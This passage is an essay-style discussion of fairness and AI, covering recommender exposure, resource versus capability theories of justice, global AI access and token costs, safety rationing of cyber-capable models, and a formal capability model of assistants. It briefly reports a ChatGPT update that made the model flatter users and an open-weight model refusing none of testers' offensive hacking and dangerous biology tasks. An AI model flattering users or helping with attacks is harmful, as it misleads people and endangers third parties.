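If the site ranks by popularity, Fay gets twice as much exposure as Gus. Personalising the list helps both Gus and the shoppers. Equal exposure helps Gus more, but 20 shoppers who prefer Fay's bowl then see Gus's first. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off on a larger scale, where showing niche films to a general audience is fairer to the films' makers but leaves viewers less satisfied.

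There are reasons to accept some of this loss. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) notes that recommender systems tend to favour already popular items, making it harder for new providers to succeed. It also cites simulations suggesting that unfair treatment gives niche providers a reason to change their work to suit the recommender. Shoppers who liked Gus's unusual bowls might eventually find that he had started copying Fay.

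Developers can penalise unequal exposure during training or re-rank the lists afterwards. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) also describes FairAgent, which uses fairness metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore train an AI system directly to distribute exposure fairly, much as they train chatbots to gain approval.

But equal exposure may not give Fay and Gus the same chance to earn a living. If Fay sells a bowl for every 10 units of exposure and Gus, who lives on an island with slow post, sells one for every 25, the equal split brings Fay 7.5 sales and Gus 3. The exposure figures don't include conversion factors such as the slow post.

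### Equal shares that some people can't use

Alan Lundgard argues in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that most fairness metrics hide differences in what people can do with their shares, because each metric, like income, can be a single number and counts a means to something people want. These same features make the metrics easy to check and compare.

Lundgard illustrates this with a job site that sends candidates timed tests before employers consider them. The site follows a fairness rule and sends extra tests to groups that employers have discriminated against. A blind candidate receives a test that doesn't work with a screen reader. By the site's measure, the candidate has had at least as many opportunities as anyone else, but none of them can lead to a job. Sending more of these tests would not help, whereas extra hours could make up for Ben's slower learning in the tutoring example.

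The job site is a hypothetical example, so it can't show how often this happens. But the problem is realistic, since Lundgard notes that such tests typically don't work with screen readers.

The second case is the autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues. Lundgard doubts that more accuracy is always a benefit. Some speakers of African-American English may welcome it because phones often mark their words as misspelled. Others may use the dialect partly to set themselves apart from the mainstream, and find it insulting or stereotyping when a phone imitates them. An accuracy score would be the same for both groups.

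This objection is more speculative than the first because nobody had asked the speakers, and satisfaction rose among the workers who stood in for them. One could reasonably conclude that the developers should ask speakers before release, but not that better predictions would harm the speakers.

Lundgard also concedes that neither case is a fair test of Rawls. A messaging app that uses one of his rules leaves out most of his theory, which puts liberties and opportunities before the difference principle, includes far more than accuracy among the primary goods, and is about the institutions of a whole society.

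As an alternative, Lundgard outlines a process in which developers work with the people a system affects:

1. They agree on the capabilities that matter for this system.
2. They choose indicators for each, such as ratings, written accounts or completion rates.
3. If they want numbers, they put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They combine the results, for example by averaging.
5. The developers redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, then raise the minimum.

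For the job site, participants might choose being able to finish a test without difficulty and reach a human recruiter. For autocomplete, they might choose enjoying the app and being able to correct or customise its suggestions. The process could reveal both problems before release, as long as screen-reader users and speakers of the dialect take part.

Averaging could still hide the original problem. A blind candidate who can't finish the test but can easily reach a recruiter would score 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5 might be above the minimum. Setting a separate minimum for each capability would prevent this. Lundgard acknowledges other difficulties, including disagreement about which capabilities matter and the risk that companies consult people only for show. He also expects companies to object to the expense, but thinks such a well-funded industry can afford it.

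### How resource theorists can reply

The simplest reply is to include accessibility in the bundle of resources. Pogge gives the example of a city whose traffic signals have lights but no sound. The city treats blind people worse than others, and might make up for it by giving them free guide dogs. Similarly, a job site that designs its tests for sighted people hasn't given blind candidates an equal share. It would owe them a test that works with a screen reader, and an outsider could check the test against published accessibility guidelines.

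This reply deals with the hiring case well. It can also help with autocomplete, since a menu for customising or switching off suggestions is a resource that a company can give everyone. But someone first has to find out which features people need, and the obvious way is to see what they can and can't do with the product. Pogge accepts that lists of capabilities can guide the choice of resources, and that evidence about how people live can expose a bad choice. A capability theorist could fairly say that the resource theorist is then relying on capabilities to decide what a fair share contains.

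The two views still differ about what justice would require if the city added audible signals. Pogge thinks it may no longer require guide dogs, even though blind people may still find it harder to get around. By the same reasoning, a job site might owe nothing more to a candidate who can complete an accessible test but takes twice as long. Someone who cares about capabilities would want the site to at least extend the time limit.

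Another reply treats disability as a lack of resources. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin counted health and physical abilities among a person's resources, and asked how much insurance people would have bought against lacking them. Society would then pay what that insurance would have paid. Compensation would be limited because people would buy only so much cover. Capability theorists find it harder to say when society has spent enough on someone whose capabilities remain low.

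Compensation works when more of a resource solves the problem. It could justify giving Ben the same six hours of tutoring he gets under equal capability, in which case the two views differ little in practice. It is much less useful to the blind job candidate, who needs a usable test more than payment for not having one.

Rawls rejected compensation of this kind, and Pogge worries that it would require the state to classify some people as worse endowed than others overall. Many disabled people resist that label. The worry also applies to capability theories that compensate people for natural disadvantages, but less so to software. A company can make a test accessible for everyone without ranking anyone, and a candidate who asks for extra time only has to say that the time limit is too short for them.

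The most general reply is that a rough standard everyone can check is better than a sensitive one officials can manipulate. To rank people by capability, officials must agree on a list of capabilities, measure each one and decide how much it counts. Suppose a job site scores 0.9 for test completion and 0.3 for access to a recruiter, while its rival scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first site wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If completion counts for only a quarter, the rival wins by 0.575 to 0.45. A company that chose its own weights could probably find some that favored it.

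Pogge takes an example from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries partly by income. In the 2002 figures, average income in the United States was 77 times that in India. Adjusting for India's lower prices reduced the ratio to 14.5. Converting to a logarithmic scale, because extra money matters less to rich people, reduced it to 1.83. Both adjustments are defensible, but a reader who saw only the final scores could not tell how large the gap in money was.

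But resource measures can also be manipulated. If the shopping site counted second place as 0.9 units of exposure instead of 0.5, the popularity ranking would give Fay 100 units and Gus 90. The split would look almost fair even though the bowls were ranked in the same order as before. Outsiders can check the site's arithmetic, but they also need a reason to accept its weights.

The capability theorist Elizabeth Anderson, in an essay summarised by the Diversity Reading List, argues that capabilities can meet the demand for a public standard and deal better than resources with discrimination against disabled people. In the hiring case, the job site could publish how many screen-reader users finish its tests as well as how many receive them. Both are simple counts, and the number who finish would reveal the problem. But to count them, the site would have to know who uses a screen reader, and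 some candidates may reasonably prefer not to tell a prospective employer.

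## Access to advanced AI as a resource

An AI system can share out job interviews or exposure, but access to the system is also a resource. A student can use a chatbot to check an essay, a farmer to identify a crop disease, and a tenant to answer an eviction letter. A resource theorist might therefore want everyone to have a fair share of AI itself. People can have access to AI in several forms:

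- permission to use the strongest models, which a developer may sell to everyone or reserve for customers it has vetted
- usage limits, such as a number of messages a day, which usually rise with the price of a subscription
- computing power, with which people can run or train models of their choice
- downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with suitable hardware run it on their own
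- a model that works well in one's own language

One form of access is often useless without another. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, roughly thirty times the memory of an ordinary laptop. A village school could legally download such a model for free but have no machine to run it on.

### Who has access now

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product, according to Microsoft estimates reported by RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The share was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 percent in Singapore and 13.4 percent in Thailand. Microsoft also compares the Global North (rich industrial countries) with the Global South (most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the figures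 for the previous quarter.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the North's rate has stayed close to 1.8 times the South's throughout. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2 percent) than in the North (4.7 percent). If growth rates stay similar, the gap in points will keep widening until the North starts to run out of new users.

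Microsoft's measure counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs several agents all day. Countries differ much more in how much they use AI than they do on that measure. In 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* compared countries' use of Claude with their working-age populations. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would predict and Canada's was 2.9 times, but India's was only 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. The average working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. Anthropic also found that 1 percent more economic output per person went with 0.7 percent more use, so one would expect a country twice as rich as another to use Claude about 60 percent more. These figures cover only one company's products, and they don't isolate the effect of price, because richer countries also have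 more office work and better internet connections.

Price probably matters. Chatbot companies have commonly charged about $20 a month for a standard paid plan, or $240 a year. That is 0.3 percent of an $80,000 income but 8 percent of a $3,000 income, and $3,000 is slightly more than India's economic output per person.

Computing capacity is more concentrated than AI use. The United States and China have 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a 2025 Microsoft report discussed in ИноСМИ's *Разрыв особенно велик* (2026). A chatbot user in Nairobi can get answers from a data centre on another continent, but a government needs capacity under its own control if it wants to train a model in local languages or keep a service running after a foreign company withdraws.

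### How far behind downloadable models are

Free model weights would be worth much less if they were years out of date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a downloadable model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better downloadable model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

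Some estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can handle.

Downloadable models are also cheaper. According to Mozilla, the best one scored three points below the best closed model in September at 60 percent of the price, and either kind could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has a stake in this comparison. A teacher who wants worksheets probably loses little by using a slightly older model. Someone competing with users of the newest model may lose more because, as the AI newsletter Interconnects points out, closed models keep being the first to handle the more valuable tasks.

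### Proposals for sharing AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in May 2024 that people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity that runs a future model. They could use their share, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research.

Suppose providers set aside enough capacity to process 80 trillion tokens (the words and fragments of words that models read and write) a day. Each of the world's 8 billion people would get 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words of English. At a price of $5 per million tokens, a day's share would sell for 5 cents and a year's for about $18. If AI became cheaper, the same share would sell for less, although its owner might be able to do more with it. Basic compute would therefore provide little income unless the shares were much larger or computing power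 became scarce.

If people can sell their shares, those who need cash would tend to sell to people and companies with money, so AI use would again follow income. A resource theorist could accept this because the sellers preferred the money. Someone who thinks every child needs AI for school would want part of each share to be impossible to sell.

Governments can also own models and computing centres. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, as Mozilla describes. India's government rents processors to researchers and start-ups at subsidised rates. The people who benefit directly from these efforts are mostly those who can build things with AI. Others benefit only if someone turns the model into a usable service and pays to run it.

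A public model can be useful without matching the best commercial one. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most by adapting cheap "small AI" to local languages and particular tasks. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. A subscription to a stronger chatbot wouldn't give them that. But the cassava model can't help a farmer's daughter with chemistry, and a country that relied only on small models would leave general-purpose assistants to people who can pay.

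Some international schemes are meant to share AI capacity between countries. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global fund that would collect money and donated computing time, then offer shared machines, data and testing tools to developers in countries that lack them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. That is about 6 cents for each person in the Global South, which could fund useful datasets and tools but not everyday access. Contributions to both schemes are voluntary, so poorer countries can't rely on them as they could if they were owed a share.

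Free and subsidised plans reach far more people with less effort. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. A company can do this quickly because it already has the product and hopes to gain customers. Once it has enough customers, it can end the offer. It can also reserve its best models for paying users, or try to recover the cost by keeping people in the app for longer, which brings the problems of designing for engagement.

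### Whether AI access is a primary good

Like Rawls's primary goods, AI is useful for a wide range of plans. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* collected interviews from Claude users in 159 countries. An American freelancer got a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. A Nigerian entrepreneur who lived hand to mouth hoped that using AI better might help to change that. The interviews included no one who had tried AI and found it useless, or had never had the chance to try it. Anthropic's *Economic Index January 2026 report* (2026) found that people use Claude mostly for work, but that coursework is more common in the poorest countries and personal use is more common in rich ones.

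One objection to treating access to AI as a separate resource is that income already covers it. Rawls didn't list telephones or electricity separately, since people with a fair income can buy them. Someone who would rather spend $20 on repairing a bicycle than on a chatbot subscription is better off with the money. A resource theorist should therefore usually prefer to give people money.

Money isn't enough when nobody sells what a person needs, such as a good model in a rarely written language. It also may not be enough when schools, employers and public offices start to assume that everyone has AI. If applicants without an assistant can no longer compete for jobs, access to AI becomes part of fair opportunity, which Rawls ranked above the distribution of income. Access is then more like a school place than like income, because a society may owe it to people even if some of them would prefer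 the cash.

People also have less control over AI access than over money. A company can change a model overnight, as OpenAI did when its April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people. A guaranteed subscription would not have prevented this. Downloaded weights offer more protection, because people can keep running a version they trust. If relying on AI erodes people's skills, more access might not always be better for them, whereas people can usually save money they don't need.

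AI access is a plausible primary good where people need it to study, work or deal with the state, but the case is weaker where it is only convenient. Even where people need it, a society would have to decide what an equal share is.

### What an equal token allowance buys

AI developers usually charge businesses and programmers by the token. The software that divides text into tokens, called a tokenizer, typically keeps common English words whole but breaks words in many other languages into pieces. If a language needs P times as many tokens as English for the same content, an allowance of T tokens holds only as much content as T/P tokens of English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found a ratio of 3.00 for Marathi with the tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so the same allowance holds a third as much content in Marathi as in English.

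In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table gives the ratios for two OpenAI tokenizers. The last column shows how much someone could read or write with an allowance that covers 300 pages in English.

| Language | Ratio, 2023 tokenizer | Ratio, 2024 tokenizer | Pages, 2024 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
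| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1.47 | 1.15 | 261 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 211 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 196 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 96 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 44 |

Hindi speakers gained a lot from the newer tokenizer, and Amharic speakers gained less. The ratios depend on the text. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, used programming lessons instead of a legal declaration and found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English with the 2024 tokenizer. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many, so a model that can read 128,000 tokens at once can take in only the equivalent of 82,000 tokens of English when the text is in Bengali. Câmara runs a company that develops language models, and so has an interest in showing that existing models serve the Global South badly, but the independent results also suggest that they do.

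The choice of supplier can matter as much as the choice of language. For the same Bengali lessons, Roy and colleagues got a ratio of 4.5 with the tokenizers of the Qwen2.5 and Mistral model families, nearly three times OpenAI's 1.56. A government that compares only prices per token could easily pick the model that costs its citizens more. Speakers of major European languages also pay extra. French needs 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), and the regional languages of France need about twice as many.

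Very little of this extra cost comes from the languages themselves. *Removable and Irreducible* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) estimated that the information in the same sentences differed by less than 6 percent across eight languages. An encoding suited to each script, trained on only 1,012 sentences, removed a median of 64 percent of the extra tokens. If the same were possible for Yoruba, its ratio would fall from 3.14 to about 1.8. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) found that languages with few speakers and non-Latin scripts fare worst, and proposed adding words to the vocabularies of existing models. However, in *The Invisible Language Tax*, adding 24,269 French tokens to one tokenizer lowered the ratio for French only from 1.56 to 1.43. Developers also have to retrain part of a model before it can use a new tokenizer.

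A resource theorist can simply propose equalising content instead of tokens. Yoruba speakers would then get 3.14 tokens for every token an English speaker gets, and anyone could check the figure by counting. Companies can also charge by the message and bear the extra cost themselves. People who write English well can avoid the extra cost by writing in English, so it falls mostly on those who can't, who are probably worse off to begin with.

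People using the same AI model can get worse results in some languages than in others. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Less meaning survived in languages with a smaller share of text on the web, a strong correlation of 0.86, though newer models are narrowing the gap. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored about 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, but by 2025 GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese on a harder version. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Japan and South Korea to models' better language skills, although both countries already had excellent internet access and plenty of skilled users.

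### Connections, skills and medicines

Microsoft's comparison of the North and South includes several conversion factors. In the South, 88.9 percent of people have electricity, 65.7 percent use the internet and 48.2 percent have basic digital skills, compared with 98.1, 90.1 and 70.1 percent in the North. A rough calculation suggests that the difference in internet use could explain nearly half the gap in AI use. In early 2026, the South had about 23 AI users for every 100 internet users. If internet use there rose to the North's level, and the new users adopted AI at the same rate, the share of people in the South using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because the people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated, and many would have trouble using AI even with a connection.

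Someone who can't read gets little from a text chatbot, no matter how much they are allowed to use it. Speech would help if the model understands the person's language and accent. Disability can also limit what a person gets from AI. The blind software professionals who needed longer to correct AI tools' mistakes got less finished work per hour from the same subscription.

Other conversion factors are external to the user. The World Bank includes weak management and institutions among the obstacles to benefiting from AI. A nurse might get a correct diagnosis from an assistant but have no medicine to give the patient, or a tenant might get an excellent letter that no court will read. More tokens would not help either of them. A government with a fixed budget might do more for the nurse's patients by spending the AI money on medicine. Anyone who compares only shares of AI could easily miss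 this.

### When one person's better agent costs another

Many benefits of AI don't depend on what other people have. If a farmer's phone identifies a cassava disease, the diagnosis is just as useful even if a neighbour has a better phone. But in a negotiation, a contest or a lawsuit, the strength of one side's AI affects what the other side gets.

Suppose Hana is selling a van to Ivo. Hana would accept as little as $6,000 and Ivo would pay up to $10,000, but neither knows the other's limit. Each uses an AI agent to bargain, and because the agents are equally good, they agree on $8,000. If Ivo then buys a better agent, it guesses Hana's limit and gets the price down to $7,000. Hana's agent works as well as before, but Hana gets $1,000 less for the van. If Hana buys the better agent too, the price returns to $8,000. If each upgrade costs $200, both end up $200 worse off than at the start,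 and neither can safely go back to the cheaper agent alone.

Better agents can also increase the total benefit. Hana's agent might discover that Ivo doesn't need the van until next month, which would save Hana $500 on a rental. If better agents made many such discoveries, both people could gain from upgrading, even if one gained more. Only the advantage that comes from taking a larger share is relative in this sense. It is likely to be large when two people haggle over a single price, and small when they can trade many things that each values differently. Landlords who negotiate with hundreds of tenants have a particular advantage because they can spread the cost of a strong agent across all those negotiations.

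A guaranteed minimum may therefore be enough for the farmer but not for Hana, who needs an agent about as good as Ivo's. Similarly, a free downloadable model that is three months behind may be excellent for studying, but its user still has to negotiate with people who have newer ones. Under universal basic compute, people who sold their shares might strengthen the agents they later have to bargain with. Equalising everyone's access would be expensive, and a narrower remedy is to equalise it between the parties to a conflict. A rental tribunal, for example, could offer both sides the same assistant, much as legal aid tries to give poor defendants a competent lawyer.

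### When developers ration access for safety

Equal access to the strongest models can also be dangerous. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software helps both the people who want to fix them and the people who want to attack the hospital. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model unusually skilled in cybersecurity, only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. A developer that releases a model's weights can't restrict access this way. GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, refused none of the tasks testers gave it in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

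Rationing advanced AI delays wider access for only a limited time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent downloadable models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. But a delay of a few months is still useful if defenders use it to repair software that everyone relies on.

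Rawls's difference principle would accept restricting access to an advanced AI model if this left the worst-off better off than equal access would. Suppose a bank and a rural clinic rate their security from 0 to 10. If everyone gets the model at once, including attackers, the bank scores 8 and the clinic 3. If only vetted organisations get it and they share their repairs, the bank scores 9 and the clinic 5, so the principle favours the restriction even though the clinic never uses the model. The principle would favour equal access if the vetted organisations repaired only their own systems. The bank would still score 9, but the clinic would score 2, because attackers would get a similar model within months and the clinic would have had no chance to prepare.

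The clinic's claim is mainly to protection, and a developer could meet it by requiring vetted users to report flaws to whoever can fix them. The developer should also say publicly who qualifies and let outsiders apply. Otherwise it will tend to choose large companies it already knows, most of them in rich countries, and overlook an independent researcher in Lagos who has nobody to vouch for them. Developers can often restrict a dangerous skill without withholding the rest of the model. For example, a student who wants help with algebra could use a version that refuses to write hacking tools.

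Vetting can also create relative advantages. A bank that gets early access to find flaws in its own systems could use the model to negotiate with suppliers or win customers from a smaller rival. Safety justifies only the defensive use, so fair terms of access would prohibit the other uses until the rival can get the model too.

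## The case for expanding people's capabilities

Capability theorists judge an AI system by what people can really do and be once they have it. If an assistant writes equally good letters for two tenants facing eviction, but only one tenant lives near a court that hears such cases, only that tenant has gained a way to keep their home.

Unused options also have value, so a tutor that prepares a pupil for university has benefited her even if she decides to become a baker. Robeyns explains that Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the other leading theorist of capabilities, favour options over achievements mainly to avoid paternalism. A company that rewarded only achieved functionings would push everyone towards the same kind of life. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) similarly argues that people should be able to choose which resources to use, how and for what purpose. Infants and people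 with advanced dementia can't make such choices, so being healthy and well fed matters more for them than having options.

Sen also distinguishes the freedom to be well off from the freedom to pursue other goals. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice may end up poorer and less safe but still be glad to have had the choice. An assistant trained to raise life satisfaction might talk this person out of leaving their career, while one judged by capabilities would have no reason to.

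### Sen's public reasoning and Nussbaum's list

Nobody can track every option a person has, so someone must decide which ones matter. Sen refuses to draw up a fixed list and would leave the choice to public discussion in each community. He counts the things people "have reason to value". Robeyns describes three readings of this phrase: what a person has concluded is valuable, what the person would value after proper reflection or debate, or what is valuable whether or not the person agrees. A developer who adopted the last reading could override users far more often than one who adopted the first.

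Nussbaum names ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a life without any one of them falls short of human dignity, so every government should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. Having more of one capability, such as play, can't make up for lacking another, such as health. She lets each country work out the details and treats the list as open to revision.

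A developer can apply Nussbaum's list before consulting anyone. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* suggests that an opaque decision system may weaken people's practical reason, and that one whose decisions they can't contest may weaken their control over their environment. Critics of the list object that it leaves too little for citizens to decide, but public discussion can end without agreement, which leaves outsiders with no standard to check a system against. A developer could reasonably start from the list and let users revise it.

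### A formal model of what a person can do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned these ideas into a mathematical model of how AI can help or wrong a person. One of their examples is an older adult with a virtual assistant. Call her Jean, and suppose that she is 81, lives alone and has begun to forget what she has bought. The model describes her situation with five quantities:

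- x is the resources she has or can get, such as money, housing, library books and the assistant itself. Information counts too, including knowing how to use the assistant.
- c is her personal characteristics, such as her eyesight, her memory and her ability to read English.
- s is the social conditions around her, such as whether a bus runs to the library and whether custom allows her to go there.
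- f is a pattern of use, meaning one way of putting her resources to work. She might have the assistant read novels aloud or plan her meals.
- b is the functionings that result, such as reading, eating well and entertaining friends.

The formula that connects them is

b = f(x; s, c)

At any given moment, Jean can choose among the resources within her reach and the ways of using them, but she can't choose her eyesight or the bus routes. Q is the set of every b she could reach through these choices:

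Q = {f(x; s, c), for every x she can obtain and every f she can carry out}

If Jean's sight fades, c changes and Q no longer includes reading, even though she has as many books as before. An assistant that reads aloud would restore some of that ability by adding to x, and eye surgery could do the same by improving c. If Jean's only problem were getting to the library, a new bus route could solve it by changing s. London and Heidari regard the choice between such remedies as an ethical question in its own right, so a developer shouldn't assume that software is the right one.

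The model then scores Jean's options in two ways. A function r scores each option on basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and compares each score with a minimum. The options that meet every minimum form a smaller set, Q*. Another function, v, scores each option separately on each of Jean's own considered goals. An option is "maximal" if no other option within reach is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

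Suppose Jean cares about cooking and privacy, and that health is the only basic capability at stake. Before she gets an assistant, she has three options:

| Option | Health (minimum 5) | Cooking | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone on ready meals | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Move in with her son Karl and cook there | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Move in with Karl and let him cook | 7 | 1 | 3 |

All three options meet the minimum for health. For both of Jean's goals, letting Karl cook is worse than living alone, so it isn't maximal. The other two are maximal, and the model doesn't rank one above the other.

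### When an assistant is permissible and when it helps

London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for a system to affect someone permissibly:

1. If the person had an option that met every minimum, at least one such option must remain. In symbols, Q* must not become empty.
2. For every maximal option the person had before, there must still be one at least as good for each of the person's goals.

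A system may therefore remove options. If Jean could no longer move in with Karl and let him cook, neither condition would fail.

Suppose an assistant plans Jean's meals, keeps track of her cupboards and talks her through recipes. She can then live alone and cook, an option that scores 7 for health, 6 for cooking and 8 for privacy. Her old options remain, so the assistant is permissible. It also helps her, because the new option matches cooking at Karl's house and gives her much more privacy.

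Suppose instead that the assistant reports Jean's movements to Karl and she can't switch this off. Her privacy when living alone falls to 4, whether or not she cooks. She is healthy and can entertain her friends, but she has lost the private life she had and nothing replaces it. The assistant breaks the second condition. An off switch would fix this, because she could still choose the private option.

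A system provides what London and Heidari call meaningful benefit if it improves someone's basic capabilities, above all by lifting the person over a minimum, or if it improves the best options the person has by their own goals. In either case, it must replace each option it takes away with one at least as good. Any other benefit is weak, such as when a smart speaker saves Jean from looking for her phone to play music. They stress the difference because a company can nearly always point to some weak benefit.

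London and Heidari's formula for improving basic capabilities needs a small correction. It counts a benefit only when a new option is better than an old one that already met every minimum. If Jean had been unable to eat properly under any arrangement, she would have had no such old option, and the formula would count no benefit even if the assistant solved the problem. They describe this kind of help as the most significant benefit, so they would presumably accept a rule that counts it.

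In London and Heidari's model, v represents well-informed, considered goals rather than passing desires. These goals are much like Harsanyi's informed preferences, so defenders of preference satisfaction may see v as their own idea. The model differs from preference satisfaction because it protects the minimums whatever Jean wants and never adds her goals into one total. Above the minimums, it has a familiar weakness because it treats v as fixed. If Chen from the tutoring example has stopped wanting difficult things, a tutor could close off the paths to them without breaking the second condition.

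### Five ways to wrong a user

An assistant can wrong Jean in several ways that one score for benefit would hide:

| Failure | What someone does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Overrides her goals for her own good, without sufficient grounds | Karl installs the monitor because he ranks her safety above her privacy |
| Coercion | Threatens to make her worse off, with no right to do so | Karl says he will stop shopping for her unless she accepts it |
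| Deception | Shapes what she knows so that she makes the choice they want | Karl hides how much the monitor records |
| Exploitation | Uses her for material gain, regardless of her goals | The maker steers her towards groceries that earn it a commission |
| Domination | Uses power over her information or circumstances to get the choice they want | A company filters the news she hears to change her vote |

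London and Heidari treat paternalism and exploitation as kinds of domination, and coercion and deception as common means of it. Most of these wrongs violate the second condition because they take away options that Jean values. The most serious also violate the first, for example by endangering her health.

Exploitation is harder to fit into the model, since Jean might freely accept an unfair deal that leaves her slightly better off. London and Heidari say that such a deal breaks the first condition, because Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being treated as an equal. This is a reasonable moral view, but the formulas themselves don't show that the deal is unfair.

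Paternalism is sometimes justified. London and Heidari give the example of someone who drags a distracted friend off the wrong train. The rescuer knows where the friend wants to go, the friend doesn't know the train is going elsewhere, there is no time to explain, and the force is proportionate. If any of these were untrue, the rescuer would have acted wrongly. Software can meet the same standard when people set it up in advance. Jean might ask her assistant to block gift-card purchases after a suspicious phone call, because she knows a frightening story could persuade her. London and Heidari expect other justified cases to be rare, since people often misjudge what someone else values.

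They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and don't intend developers to put it into code and automate compliance with it. They expect any automated version to face serious ethical and technical difficulties. For example, a program would need to know Jean's considered goals, which even her son gets wrong, and every life she could lead but doesn't. Researchers who want a quantity that an AI agent can maximise have to simplify the idea much further.

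### Capabilities in audits, design and policy

People can use capabilities to check a product without calculating Q. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose that auditors of medical AI ask which conversion factors a tool's designers assume its users have. They apply the question to a widely used American algorithm studied by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, which rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used past healthcare spending as a proxy for need. Spending reflects need only among people who can get care, so the designers had in effect assumed that everyone had insurance, a nearby clinic and time to visit it.

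Ratti and Graves's audit has four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool.
2. Software flags the passages that involve data or assumptions about conversion factors.
3. Ethicists or social scientists examine those passages and work out who could be unable to benefit.
4. They meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

One illustration is an imagined programme that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose recipients from medical records. The designers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. They may exclude scanned records because these contain more errors, and so miss patients from poorer areas whose clinics still use paper. A patient with a gap in their test results might not be following medical advice, but they might also have no bus to the clinic or be testing at home. Auditors would also ask whether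 the programme supports people's own decisions about food, since delivering meals that nobody wants to eat achieves little.

These questions are easy to ask and could catch serious mistakes before release. But Ratti and Graves have not yet tried their procedure on a real product, and they consider only health, although Nussbaum's theory forbids trading health against the other nine capabilities. The auditors also work inside the company, which could ignore them.

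Capability-sensitive design addresses the same concerns earlier, while developers are still deciding what to build. The ethicist Naomi Jacobs created it by combining Nussbaum's list with value-sensitive design, an established method for building technology around the values of the people it affects. According to *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026), Jacobs uses a "capability hierarchy", which follows an earlier scheme in which designers translate a value into norms and the norms into specific requirements. For Jean's assistant, the capability might be control over one's environment, the norm might be that she decides who sees her data, and the requirement might be a physical off switch. London and Heidari see their model as complementing this method, but add that fixing a deficit in a capability should also help the person pursue something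 they care about.

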